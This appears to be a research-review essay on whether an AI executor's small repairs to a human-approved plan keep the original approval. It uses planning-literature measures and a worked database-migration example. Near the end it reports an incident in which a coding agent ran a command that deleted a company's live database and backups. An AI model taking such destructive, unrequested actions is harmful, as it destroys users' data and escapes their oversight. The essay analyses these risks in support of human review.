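# Whether plans that stay close to an approved original keep its approved properties

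## Approved plans, repairs and the distance between two plans

Plan repair means changing a plan that has stopped working while keeping most of its steps. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead to a goal, have worked on it since the early 1970s, mostly to save computation. When a person had to approve the plan before an AI system could start on it, repair also raises the question of whether the approval still applies. The person agreed to one list of steps, but after a failure the system runs a slightly different one. People may naturally assume that the approval still applies because the two lists are nearly the same.

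That supposition contains two claims. The factual claim, inheritance of the property, is that the changed plan still has whatever made the person approve the original. The claim about authority, inheritance of permission, is that the original approval also covers the changed plan. Either claim can be true when the other is false. For example, a repair may be entirely safe even though the system should have asked before making it, and a system with standing permission to make small changes may make one that loses data.

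### Who approves and who executes

The approver is the person or body that reviews a plan and allows it to go ahead. The executor is the AI system that carries the plan out and may be free to change it. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, separates these roles in its plan mode. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the agent reads files, explores and writes a plan in this mode, and its edits to the code generally stay blocked until the user approves. The user's options then include reviewing each edit individually and using an automatic mode, in which a second AI model checks actions before they run and blocks, among other things, those that go beyond the user's request. The same approved plan can therefore leave the executor with a lot of freedom to change it or hardly any, depending on which option the user chooses.

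Some approvals set limits more than they specify steps. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that shows a scientist a card listing the sample wells it may touch, the objective, the budget of injections and the locked method. The agent can't send anything to the instrument until the scientist clicks Approve. After that, it works without further sign-off, and software checks every submission against the approved terms. A scientist who approves such a card knows what may vary and what may not, which someone approving a written list of steps may never have considered.

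Users complain when agents depart from the expected course, such as an agreed plan. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) examined 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 instances of an agent handling a delegated task in a way its user did not expect. Of these, 763 (11.5%) were departures from the expected course. People post about what annoyed them, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents do this.

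### Why plans break, and what an executor can do about it

Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, give two reasons for replacing a plan during execution: the world differs from what the planner expected, or the goals change. Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025), in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared*, write that such differences usually come from outside events and the actions of other agents. If the remaining steps can still run from the unexpected state, the executor can carry on without a new plan.

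*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) distinguishes between repairing a plan, replanning, and abandoning the goal, which can include handing the matter to a human. *Plan Commitment* (Babli, Sapena and Onaindia, 2023) contrasts the first two. Replanning calls the planner again from the current situation and ignores the existing plan, while repair keeps as much of the existing plan's parts and structure as it can and adapts them. One of the earliest planning robots did something like repair. According to *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues), a monitor named PLANEX detected when the robot's plan had failed, and the STRIPS planner then looked for actions that would return the world to a state from which the old plan could resume.

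In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared full replanning with repair by withdrawing one flight, hotel or attraction from itineraries that a traveller had accepted. One withdrawal can disrupt other parts of the plan, since a replacement flight may land too late for a visit later that day. In some of the 500 cases, no solution existed and the system was supposed to refuse. The best full-replanning system succeeded in 97.0% of cases and a repair system in 96.8%, a difference of one case. But successful replanning changed about 6.6 items and kept 65% of the accepted itinerary, while successful repairs changed one item and kept about 93%.

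"Repair" has no single formal definition. Zaidins and colleagues proved that three recent repair algorithms satisfy three different definitions. Suppose a task calls for steps a, b and c, but after b, step c cannot run. Two of the algorithms will restart the task using another method, so the full sequence is a, b, a′, b′, c′. The third rejects that sequence because no method for the task would have produced it from the start. For most purposes, it is enough to say that a repair keeps most of the old steps, while replanning starts afresh.

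### A plan as a sequence of states

Planning researchers have an exact notion of a plan, which Saetti and Scala (2025), in *Optimally stable plan repair*, set out. A fact is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the old database exists". A state is the set of facts true at one time. An action has preconditions, which must hold for it to run, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. If action a runs in state s, the new state is

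s′ = (s \ eff⁻(a)) ∪ eff⁺(a),

that is, the old state without the facts that a makes false, plus the facts that a makes true. A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ. Starting from s₀, it produces the states s₁, …, sₙ. It solves the problem if the preconditions of every action hold in the state just before that action and the goal holds in the last state, sₙ. Each action also has a cost of zero or more, and the cost of the plan is their sum.

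Suppose a company wants to move its customer database to a new server. An AI system proposes six steps, and an engineer approves them. The costs of the steps are invented for this example but plausible.

| Step | What must hold for it to run | What it changes | Total cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop new writes | Writes are on | Writes are off | $10 |
| 2. Copy the data to the new server | The old database exists; the new server is running | The new server holds a copy | $310 |
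| 3. Compare the copies | Both databases exist | The new copy counts as verified | $410 |
| 4. Point users to the new server | The new server is running | Users are on the new server | $420 |
| 5. Allow writes again | Writes are off | Writes are on | $430 |
| 6. Delete the old database | The old database exists | The old database is gone | $440 |

The preconditions cover only what the machines need to run a command. Deleting the old database, for example, requires only that it exist. The engineer knows that deleting it first would be a disaster, but the plan records this only in the order of its steps, not in the middle column.

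The model is also deterministic, meaning that each action always has its listed effects, so step 3 always ends with a verified copy. On a real server, the comparison may reveal missing records. The observed state then differs from the expected one, and the plan breaks in the way Fox and colleagues describe.

### Four reasons for approving the move

An approved property is something true of the original plan that was a reason for approving it. (That the plan has six steps is true of it too, but nobody approved it for that.) The engineer had four reasons:

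- Users end on the new server with all their data.
- A verified complete copy of the data exists at every moment.
- No data leaves the company's machines.
- The cost stays under a ceiling of $500.

Checking the approved properties takes four different kinds of work. The end state alone shows whether users end up on the new server with all their data, so a plan that lost half the records along the way and restored them from tape would pass.

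A verified complete copy must exist in every state, so a single state without one violates the property. The old database qualifies from s₀ to s₄. It is the original, and it stays complete until step 5, when new records start going only to the new server. The new database qualifies from s₃, after the comparison in step 3, to s₆. The two ranges overlap, so every state has a verified copy. This check covers only the states before and after each step, because a classical plan does not represent what happens during a step. It would miss a copying program that damaged its source partway through and repaired it before finishing.

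Cost accumulates across steps, so whether step 6 is affordable depends on what the first five cost. No single step here exceeds the cost ceiling on its own. The approved plan costs $440 in total, which is $60 below the ceiling.

The table has no column for where the data goes, which is a matter of information flow. Suppose step 2 sent the records through an outside company's transfer service. The new server would still hold the same copy, the comparison would succeed, and every state in the sequence would look the same as before. Adding the fact "an outside machine has received customer data", which no later action can make false, would fix this, provided someone thinks of it. The property then becomes one that every state must satisfy, like the verified copy.

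Under the formal definition, a plan solves a planning problem if it reaches the goal and each action's preconditions hold when it is carried out. The definition includes costs but sets no limit on them, and it requires nothing else of the states along the way. An executor that repairs the database plan until it "solves the problem" again has therefore confirmed only one of the engineer's four reasons, unless someone wrote the other three into the problem. Yuan and colleagues' test also requires a revised itinerary to meet the traveller's budget, timing and other requirements, and the system may not quietly relax any of them to make the problem solvable.

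### Counting the difference

Plan distance is a number for how much two plans differ, and plan stability is the planning literature's name for keeping that number small, which researchers value partly because it spares people who have already checked the old plan. The standard measure comes from Fox and colleagues. For an old plan π and a new plan π′,

D(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|,

the number of actions found only in the old plan plus the number found only in the new one. In the version that Saetti and Scala give, repeated actions count: if the old plan contains an action once and the new plan contains it three times, that adds 2.

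An edit means substituting, adding, removing or moving one step. Below are the results of three single edits to the database plan. Each comparison is between whole plans, including any finished steps in both.

1. The usual network link fails and the executor copies the data over a backup link. The old copying step is only in the old plan and the new copying step is only in the new one, so D = 1 + 1 = 2.
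2. The executor runs the comparison twice in a row to be sure. The new plan has one extra action and lacks none, so D = 0 + 1 = 1. Dropping a step would also give 1.
3. The executor deletes the old database before it allows writes again, swapping steps 5 and 6. Both plans contain the same six actions, so D = 0 + 0 = 0.

The formula does not take the order of steps into account. Six different steps can be arranged in 720 orders, all at distance 0 from the plan the engineer approved. Researchers have also proposed other measures. Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, count changes of order and differences in the final state. Talamadupula and colleagues suggest comparing which steps supply the conditions for which others, and Babli and colleagues compare the objects and resources that the plans use.

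The choice of measure matters when it is used to set an edit budget, the largest distance an executor may move from the approved plan without asking. With a budget of 2 under the standard measure, the executor may substitute one step or add two, and may reorder steps without limit. Yuan and colleagues count a replaced item as one change, while the formula of Fox and colleagues would count it as two. A budget of 2 on Yuan and colleagues' scale would therefore allow two replacements.

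The distance does not track the number of moves either. Saetti and Scala illustrate this with a robot that has to walk across a grid to fetch a key. Its plan has seven moves, but after the first it runs into a wall that was not on the map. A fresh route from there takes six more moves and lies at distance 11 from the original plan. The nearest workable plan, at distance 7, steps around the wall and rejoins the old path, but takes eight more moves. Counting the move already made, the fresh route takes seven moves, the same as the original plan, and the repair takes nine. If someone had approved the plan on condition that the robot make no more than eight moves, only the more distant plan would meet that condition.

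## The argument that a small repair keeps the approval

Shortly after the database move begins, the usual network link fails, and the executor could switch to the backup link. The engineer is asleep. Step 1 has already stopped new writes, so customers can't save anything until the move finishes or someone undoes it. Many people would want the executor to carry on, probably because the plan would be basically the same.

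That reason is short for an argument with five premises:

1. The original plan has the approved property in the situation in which it will run.
2. The repaired plan differs from the original in few steps.
3. Few changed steps mean little change in what happens.
4. Little change in what happens leaves the property intact.
5. A plan with the properties that led the approver to accept the original counts as approved.

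Premises 1 to 4 imply that the repaired plan inherits the property, and premise 5 adds that it therefore inherits the permission. For example, the engineer's second reason for approving the move was that a verified complete copy of the data exists at every moment. The original plan has this property. The repair changes only one of the six steps, sending the data over a different cable. The choice of cable doesn't affect whether a verified copy exists, so the repaired plan has the property too.

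Premise 5 applies only if the argument succeeds for each approved property. The argument looks sound for the verified copy and the backup link. Whether it holds for the engineer's third reason, that no data leaves the company's machines, depends on who owns the backup link.

Premise 1 needs a charitable reading, because the link is down and the original plan can no longer run as written. A defender would say the plan had the property under the conditions the engineer had in mind, and that those conditions still hold apart from the dead link.

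The words "few" and "little" each appear in two premises, and each word also has to mean the same amount in both. Let D be the plan distance and C some measure of how differently events turn out. Premise 2 is that D is at most some number k. Premise 3 is that whenever D is at most k, C is at most some amount e, and premise 4 is that whenever C is at most e, the property survives. Someone might defend premise 3 with a large e (customers wait another hour) and premise 4 with a small one (nobody could tell the difference). Both premises would then be true, but they wouldn't imply that the property survives.

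Planning researchers have several formulas for D, but the argument also requires one for C. Patrón and Birch suggest using the share of all facts that are true in one plan's final state and false in the other's, partly because the standard distance does not measure outcomes. For a property such as the verified copy, C would also have to cover the intermediate states.

### What planning researchers claim for stability

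The researchers who recommend small repairs don't state this argument. They argue mostly from the needs of the people and machines that rely on the old plan. Fox and colleagues, who introduced plan stability, held that observers and cooperating agents depend on plans being predictable. Zaidins and colleagues note that Fox's group took the word "stability" from control theory, where, roughly, a system is stable if a small push leads to only a small departure from its course. In planning, the word describes how much of the original list of actions is kept, regardless of what those actions do, so using it makes premise 3 sound truer than it may be.

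Others are concerned with the human user. Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020) write in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning* that radical changes to a plan after a trivial upset confuse people, though their experiments involve no users. Saetti and Scala (2022) come closest to the argument about approval in *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*. They think stability matters when people have already put considerable effort into validating the plan. A new plan that stays close to the old one is then easier on the people watching, because the system keeps behaving consistently.

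In *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014) call the saved effort "reverification complexity", meaning the work of comparing an old plan with a new candidate to see whether the new one can run. They list three reasons for doing this work: other agents may have built their own plans on the old one, a supervisor may want an explanation, or the planner's model of the world may be incomplete, so that a new plan needs further simulation. The reason affects which changes to count. An agent warning others about a change need only mention the actions it has dropped, while a supervisor will also want to hear about the ones it has added.

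All of this is a good reason to repair a plan rather than replan when somebody will check the result. If the engineer has to approve a new plan at three in the morning, one changed line is much easier to review than six. But none of these researchers claims that a small repair makes review unnecessary, which is the conclusion of the five-premise argument.

There is some evidence against the claim about cooperating agents. Babli and colleagues point out that Fox and colleagues made it informally and never tested it in a community of agents. Talamadupula and colleagues did test it, in simulated warehouses where forklifts and transports carry packages to packing stations. When packages fell off or vehicles broke down, a planner replaced the plan by taking any workable one, looking for the one that kept the most old actions, or looking for the one that kept the most commitments to other agents,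 such as delivering a package to a particular packer.

Across 48 problems of increasing size, the plans chosen for similarity generally broke the most commitments, more even than plans made from scratch. Talamadupula and colleagues offer two explanations. The few actions that changed may have been the ones the commitments depended on, and some of the unchanged actions may no longer have kept a commitment because the world had changed. The test used only one artificial domain and one planner, so it doesn't establish that similar plans usually disturb other agents more. It does show that counting changed actions can be a poor guide to whether other agents can still rely on a plan. Babli and colleagues similarly found that two new plans at the same distance from the old one could cause different amounts of disruption to other agents.

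### How much of the old plan survives a repair

Premise 2 has the best evidence behind it. Fox and colleagues compared replanning with a repair method built on an existing planner, LPG. According to Tewari, in DriverLog-Time, a test domain where drivers and trucks deliver packages, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66.0%. These percentages cover only the start of the plan. Tewari also relays Fox and colleagues' findings that as little as 15–20% of an original plan survived replanning and that the advantage of repair grew with problem size.

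In those experiments, the disruption always came before the first action. Goldman and colleagues extended the repair method to plans that fail partway through, which is the usual case for an executor, and tested it alongside a repair method of their own. They used more than 700 problems in three domains and introduced disruptions such as failed shipments, lost samples and a satellite losing power. With both methods, the repaired plans stayed closer to the originals than fresh plans did. The team measured closeness by how well a compression program can shrink two plans together. Unlike the standard distance, this measure depends on the order of the steps. Repair with the LPG method clearly saved time in only one of the three domains, and most problems in another took 0.02 seconds whether the plan was repaired or made from scratch.

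Saetti and Scala looked for the workable plan closest to the old one. Their method rewrites the planning problem so that an ordinary planner will find it. Each new action, each extra use of an old action, and each old action left out adds 1 to a plan's total, so the plan with the lowest total is the closest. With a planner called Delfi1, the average distance from the old plan in seven test domains ranged from 0 to about 12 for these repairs and from about 4 to 36 for replanning.

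They also proved that the method finds a plan whenever one exists, that this plan reaches the goal, and that no other plan that reaches the goal is closer to the original. Someone skimming the paper might take this as proof that approval carries over, but the theorem guarantees only the first of the engineer's four reasons, that the plan reaches the goal. It doesn't guarantee that the plan stays under the cost ceiling, for example, because the charges of 0 and 1 replace the real costs of the actions. A new step that costs $5 adds as much to the distance as one that costs $5,000.

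### A price on changed steps

Tewari's November 2026 paper gives the fullest account of when an agent should stick to a broken plan. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an AI-focused investment firm, and discloses that he may hold investments that the paper's themes could affect. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments with working agents.

In the model, an agent whose plan has broken compares two payoffs:

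repair: V − Δ − c_R − σD_R

replanning: V − c_P − σD_P

V is the value of the best plan now available, and Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is. The effort of working out the repair is c_R, and the effort of working out a fresh plan is c_P. D_R and D_P are the distances of the repaired and fresh plans from the old one. The stability price, σ, is a penalty for each action dropped or added. It represents the trouble that a change causes everyone who relies on the old plan, including overseers who may have approved it.

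Setting the two payoffs equal gives the price above which the agent should keep a worse plan because it is closer:

σ* = (Δ + c_R − c_P) / (D_P − D_R).

Suppose, using invented amounts, that the repaired database plan costs $30 more to run than the best fresh one, and that computing the repair costs $1 while computing a fresh plan costs $5. The repair drops one step and adds another, so its distance from the original is 2. The fresh plan also has six steps but shares only one with the original, so its distance is 10. Then σ* = (30 + 1 − 5) / (10 − 2) = $3.25. The agent should repair if each dropped or added action causes more than $3.25 worth of trouble, and start afresh if it causes less.

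If replanning becomes free, the break-even price rises to 31/8, or about $3.88, because repair no longer saves anything on planning. An agent that pays no stability price then has no reason to keep the old plan, and it will replan after every disturbance, provided the fresh plan is better than giving up. Tewari concludes that as language models make planning cheaper, developers who want agents to stick to their plans will have to charge them for changes. He makes an exception for small repairs that are also free and just as good as fresh plans, which an agent may go on making without a stability price.

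Tewari notes in passing that the trouble caused by a change may come in two parts, a fixed amount for any change and a further amount for each changed action. The fixed part is the same whether the agent repairs or replans, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. If the engineer has to reread the whole plan after any change, a close plan therefore takes no less work to review than a distant one of the same length. Closeness saves reviewing time only if the engineer can check just the changed steps. That is safe only if the unchanged steps still do what they did before, and the engineer would have to know that they do.

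The stability price is a charge for disturbing people, so it doesn't indicate which changes are dangerous. At $3.25 per action, substituting one step costs the executor $6.50, whether the new step sends the data over another cable or deletes the only complete copy. Tewari doesn't claim that the price measures danger. In his model, an existing approval makes a plan more expensive to change, but the model doesn't address whether the changed plan deserves the same approval.

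### The probabilistic version

A defender can replace premises 3 and 4, which allow no exceptions, with the claim that repairs of this size rarely destroy an approved property. The conclusion then becomes that the repaired plan probably has the property, and that checking would take more effort than it is worth. People who act on a familiar plan usually assume only this weaker version, that a small edit is likely enough to be harmless that they can skip the review.

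Whether that is so depends on more than how rare the harm is. Let p be the probability that the repair destroys the property, H the cost if it does, q the probability that a review would catch the problem, and r the cost of the review, including the cost of waiting for it. Skipping the review makes sense if

p × q × H < r.

The defender's strongest point is that the engineer is asleep, so a review would have to wait until morning. Suppose that waiting would cost the company $2,000 in lost orders, that losing the customer data would cost $1 million, and that a tired engineer would catch four bad repairs out of five. Then skipping the review is the better choice if fewer than 1 in 400 such repairs lose the data, which may well be true of switching to a backup link. If the engineer is at the next desk and can check the change for $10, the threshold falls to 1 in 80,000, and the defender would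 need to know much more about backup links to be confident that the switch is that safe.

Whether to make a repair also depends on which approved property it threatens. Suppose a repair might push the total $100 over the cost ceiling, but skipping it would lose $2,000 in orders. Even if the overrun were certain, the repair would be worth making unless the ceiling matters for some reason besides the money. An executor limited to two edits, whichever property is at risk, would treat the threat to the data and the threat to the ceiling alike, because both repairs are the same size.

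In this version, plan distance is only evidence about p, and it's useful to the extent that closer plans do less harm. The definition of distance doesn't guarantee that they do. A defender of the argument needs records of how often small changes go wrong, preferably changes that similar executors made to similar plans. The experiments on plan stability measured how much of the plan survived and how long the planner took, not how often small changes went wrong.

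### Having the properties and having permission

Someone could accept the first four premises and still reject premise 5, because a safe repair may break an instruction to ask first.

Taken literally, premise 5 also makes closeness irrelevant. Suppose the executor replaces the plan with six entirely different steps, at distance 12, and the new plan provably has all four properties. By premise 5, the engineer has approved this plan too. Many engineers would object that they had never seen it. An engineer who accepts the backup link but objects to the new plan must have cared about something besides the four properties. Perhaps the engineer knew the original commands and could have fixed them if they went wrong. The defender can add this as a fifth reason, but the engineer never wrote it down, so the executor couldn't have checked it.

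Premise 5 is most plausible when the approver has stated the terms in advance, as with the card the laboratory agent shows a scientist. Any submission within the approved terms has permission, even if it looks little like other submissions.

An approver can also grant permission directly. If the engineer says "change up to two steps without asking", that instruction permits the executor to switch to the backup link, and premises 3 to 5 aren't needed to justify the switch. The engineer may have set the limit at two because such small changes seemed to do little harm. Premises 3 and 4 are then the engineer's reasons for giving the permission, and if they turn out to be false, the data will still be lost even though the executor acted within its authority.

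## How one substituted or reordered step changes the outcome

Premise 3 is that changing only a few steps changes little about what happens. The database plan is small enough to test this by hand, by comparing edits that are equally far from the approved plan.

| Edit | Distance D | What happens | Approved property broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap steps 5 and 6 | 0 | The old database goes just before writes resume | None |
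| Swap steps 4 and 5 | 0 | Customers write to a database that the executor then deletes | All data kept; verified complete copy |
| Delete before comparing | 0 | Only an unchecked copy remains | Verified complete copy |
| Add a $20 check of disk space | 1 | The total is $460 | None |
| Run the comparison twice | 1 | The total is $540 | Cost ceiling |
| Copy over another internal link | 2 | The data arrives as planned | None |
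| Copy through outside storage | 2 | The data arrives as planned | No data leaves |

Swapping steps 5 and 6 is harmless because the new server already has a verified copy and users are already on it. Swapping steps 4 and 5 can lose data, even though the deletion stays last, because customers can then save records on the old server after the copying has finished. Those records exist only in the old database, which step 6 deletes. If redirecting users takes two minutes and customers save five records a second, 600 records are lost.

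The formal plan doesn't show this loss because customers' writes are not steps in it. Every precondition in the original table still holds, and the final state contains the same facts as before. The new copy still counts as verified, although it became incomplete when the first customer wrote to the old server. Under Patrón and Birch's comparison of final states, the difference would be zero.

If losing 600 records out of 50 million counts as a small change in what happens, premise 3 holds. Premise 4 still fails, because the engineer required that users keep all their data, and losing even one record violates that. Similarly, the cost can change gradually, but the plan is either within the cost ceiling or over it. The approved plan's margin, meaning how far it is from violating a property, is $60 for cost and zero for lost records.

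### Causal links

Planning researchers explain many such failures with causal links. A causal link records that one step supplies a condition that a later step needs. In the database plan, step 2 puts a database on the new server and step 3 needs it there. Another step threatens the link if it destroys the condition and could run between the two linked steps.

Siddiqui and Haslum, in *Plan Quality Optimisation via Block Decomposition*, give three reasons why one step may have to come before another. The earlier step may supply something the later step needs. It may need something the later step destroys, which is why the comparison has to come before the deletion. Or it may destroy something the later step supplies. For example, if the plan included wiping the new server's disk, the executor would have to do that before copying the data.

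Their program makes plans more efficient by replacing parts of them, and when it combines several replacements it must check for new conflicts. A replacement may need something extra, fail to supply something a later step relied on, or destroy something the original left alone. Suppose the executor replaces the copy command with a move command, which removes each record from the old server after it reaches the new one. The distance is 2, the same as for the backup link. The move command supplies everything the copy command did, but it also destroys the old database, so the comparison can't run.

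An executor that checks preconditions before starting would catch this mistake but not the swap of steps 4 and 5, because the plan doesn't record the condition that the swap destroys. The preconditions in the engineer's table produce only two causal links. Step 1 turns off writes, as step 5 requires, and step 2 creates the new database that step 3 needs. No step lists the comparison's success as a precondition.

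*Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search* (Nakhost and Müller, 2010) describes a method for shortening plans. It tentatively removes a step, along with any later steps that can no longer run, and keeps the shorter plan if it still reaches the goal. Suppose the goal is that users are on the new server, a copy of the data is there and the old database is gone. The method would remove step 1, step 5, which can't run because writes were never turned off, and the comparison. The remaining plan copies a database that customers are still changing, sends users to the unchecked copy and deletes the original. It is formally correct and at distance 3 from the approved plan.

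The engineer could prevent this by writing down the missing preconditions:

- Copying requires writes to be off.
- Redirecting users requires a verified copy.
- Allowing writes requires users to be on the new server.
- Deleting the old database requires a verified copy and users on the new server.

An ordinary precondition check would then accept the swap of steps 5 and 6 and reject the other two reorderings in the table. It would still accept both copying through outside storage and the second comparison that takes the plan over budget.

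### Steps that the executor cannot undo

When the executor swaps steps 4 and 5, the 600 records stay on the old server until step 6 runs, so anyone who notices the mistake before then can still copy them across. The deletion in step 6 makes the loss permanent, even though the executor didn't change that step. A reviewer who checked only the changed steps would therefore miss the deletion.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions by whether they can be undone. Some change nothing, such as reading a file, and some have an exact inverse, such as creating a file. Others can't be reversed exactly but have an acceptable remedy, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee. Irreversible actions, such as deleting unique data without a backup, have no remedy or only a prohibitively expensive one. The paper concerns users who change their instructions partway through a task,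 but the same reasoning applies to a mistaken repair. Once an irreversible action has violated a requirement, no later plan can fully satisfy it. Zhai and colleagues suggest postponing irreversible steps, as the engineer did by putting the deletion last.

An irreversible action can also lead to a dead end, a state from which the goal is unreachable, as *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) explains. If the goal includes a verified copy, deleting the old database before comparing it with the copy leads to a dead end, because no available action can restore the database.

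*On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings* (2011) proves that a solvable problem has no dead ends if every action has an inverse, and finds that most benchmark planning problems are of this kind. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) gives the example of Logistics, a package-delivery domain. A truck that drives to the wrong depot can drive back, so a bad edit wastes time and fuel, but the package can still arrive. Researchers often test plan repair on delivery problems, but success there is weak evidence about plans that include deletions.

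*Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* shows that even an inexact inverse rules out a dead end if it restores whatever the action destroyed without destroying anything that was true before. If the company had a backup of the old database, a restore command could meet this condition.

A backup can't undo the release of data to outsiders. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, an agent that can already write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Copying the database through outside storage fails the third requirement because the storage company has received the files, even if the executor later deletes them from its server.

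Waghmare and Sufi also drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools that agents can use. They rated 203 tools above the lowest of their five classes, including 115 in the highest, which covers actions such as sending content to outsiders. The ratings are judgments made with AI assistance. When one of the two reviewed a sample of 148 tools, also with AI assistance, he agreed with the draft on 75 and rated 67 higher. Even so, the figures suggest that many of the tools an executor might choose as substitutes take actions that can't be reliably undone.

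Some actions are much harder to undo than others. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) describe a shopping agent for which returning an item has a cost of 10 and every other action has a cost of 1. Undoing the addition of an item to the cart costs 1. Undoing an order that has already shipped costs at least 12, because the agent must return the item, search for it again and put it back in the cart. That cost has no upper limit, because the item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to add it. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps ask a person before taking an action whose recovery cost has no acceptable limit. Yet replacing "add to cart" with "place order" uses no more of an edit budget than replacing one internal link with another.

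### How many steps need rechecking

Tewari's validation footprint estimates how much of a plan needs rechecking after a repair. It consists of the changed step and every later step that depends on it, directly or through other steps.

Let r(a) be the number of later steps that depend on step a. The footprint of a is then 1 + r(a). If each of the plan's n steps is equally likely to be the one that changes, the expected footprint is the average of these values:

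E = (1/n) × Σ [1 + r(a)] = 1 + R/n,

where R is the sum of all the r(a), or the number of ordered pairs of steps in which the later step depends on the earlier one.

In a fully serial plan of six steps, each step depends on all those before it. Five steps depend on the first, four on the second, and so on, so the total number of dependencies is R = 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 15. The expected footprint, the average number of steps that need rechecking after one substitution, is 1 + 15/6 = 3.5. If the six steps are independent, R = 0 and only the changed step needs rechecking. Two separate chains of three steps give an expected footprint of 2. Tewari proves that the expected footprint of a plan with n steps never exceeds (n + 1)/2, the value for a fully serial plan. In a serial plan of 100 steps, one substitution means rechecking 50.5 steps on average, although the plan distance is still 2.

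Once the engineer adds the missing preconditions, the database plan is almost serial. Only steps 5 and 6 don't depend on each other, so R is 14 and the expected footprint is about 3.3. With only the preconditions in the original table, R is 2 and the expected footprint is about 1.3. An executor working from that table would conclude that most changes affect little else, because nobody wrote down why the steps are in that order.

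The footprint can also be too large. Tewari describes it as a worst case, since a substitute with the same effects as the original leaves the later steps with everything they need. Once the engineer knows that the backup link delivers the same data, they don't need to recheck whether steps 3 to 6 can run. The footprint also varies widely between steps, which the average doesn't show. Once the missing preconditions are written down, a change to step 1 affects the whole plan, while a change to step 6 affects only that step.

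The footprint's more dangerous errors are omissions. It covers steps that relied on what the old step supplied, but it can miss steps that the new one harms. No later step depends on the deletion, so its footprint contains only the deletion itself. If the executor moves the deletion ahead of the comparison, the deletion ruins the comparison, but the footprint misses this because the comparison never depended on the deletion. To catch this, someone has to check the changed step's effects against what every step that will run after it requires, and consider anything outside the plan that the new step might damage.

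In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that provides software to car rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent hit a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes. It tried to fix the problem with a single command that deleted a storage volume. That volume held both the live database and its backups, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026), so the command destroyed both. A list of what the staging task's steps could affect would probably have left out the live database, because a test environment isn't supposed to depend on it. The hosting company later restored the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's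 entire database*.

The footprint also doesn't show a change's effect on totals. Running the comparison twice doesn't affect any later step, but it puts the plan $40 over the cost ceiling. To catch this, the executor has to add up the cost of the whole plan again, including what it has already spent.

### Distances that count order and dependencies

One could reply that the standard distance is too crude, and that premise 3 would hold with a measure that counted order and dependencies. Researchers who want planners to produce varied plans have tried several other measures. Bryce notes in *Landmark-Based Plan Distance Measures for Diverse Planning* that earlier methods compared plans by their actions, their causal links or the states they pass through.

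None of these measures would distinguish the harmless swap of steps 5 and 6 from the harmful swap of steps 4 and 5. A measure of order gives both swaps the same distance because each exchanges two neighbouring steps. A measure of states does too, because each changes two facts in one intermediate state. Both swaps also preserve the two causal links in the original table.

Giving extra weight to dangerous steps would make the harmless swap count as more serious than the harmful one, because the harmless swap moves the deletion, while the harmful one moves two steps that the executor could easily undo.

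Once the engineer has written down the missing preconditions, causal links distinguish between the swaps. Swapping steps 4 and 5 then breaks a link, because allowing writes requires users to be on the new server. But an ordinary precondition check would already reject that plan, so the executor wouldn't need to measure its distance from the approved one.

Copying through outside storage is a harder test, because no recorded state shows where the data went. Like copying over another internal link, it replaces one step and supplies the same condition to the comparison. Goldman and Kuter (2015), in *Measuring Plan Diversity*, proposed measuring distance with a compression program because of flaws in earlier measures. A compression program uses only the plan's text, so the distance to the outside-storage plan would depend partly on the name a programmer gave the new command. Bryce's measure compares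 plans by the landmarks they satisfy, which are conditions that any successful plan must meet in some way. It would probably treat the two copying routes as alike if the only relevant landmark is that the data reaches the new server.

*Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (2023) argues that measures based only on a plan's structure sometimes miss why two plans differ. According to *Generating Diverse Plans Using Quantitative and Qualitative Plan Distance Metrics*, a general-purpose measure takes little work to set up but can miss differences that matter to users, while one based on the characteristics of a particular domain is more useful in practice but may require someone to supply a lot of domain knowledge.

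For the database, the engineer could supply the fact "an outside machine has received customer data" and give it a weight of 50, which would put copying through outside storage far from the approved plan. But once the engineer has written down that fact, they can forbid any repair that makes it true, and the executor can check each repair against that rule without calculating a distance. Forbidding it is also safer, because an executor with an edit budget of 60 could still send the data outside.

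## When the situation has changed since the plan was approved

An engineer who approves the database plan judges how it will turn out in the situation they expect, for example one where the network works and nobody else is changing the database. Premise 1 is that the original plan has the approved property in the situation where it will run. But an executor usually repairs a plan because the situation differs from what someone expected, so the need for a repair is some evidence against premise 1.

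Sometimes only the network link has changed, and the repair deals with it. But suppose the usual link is down because the network team is doing maintenance that night, which the engineer didn't know about. The executor copies the data over the backup link, and steps 3, 4 and 5 go as planned. Then the maintenance resets the company's routing to last week's settings, which sends customers back to the old server. They save new records there, and step 6 deletes those records.

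The executor changed only step 2, and the new version worked. The loss came from steps that the engineer had approved and nobody had changed. The original plan would have lost the same records if the link had stayed up, so staying close to it did not prevent the loss.

### How much a fault says about the rest of the plan

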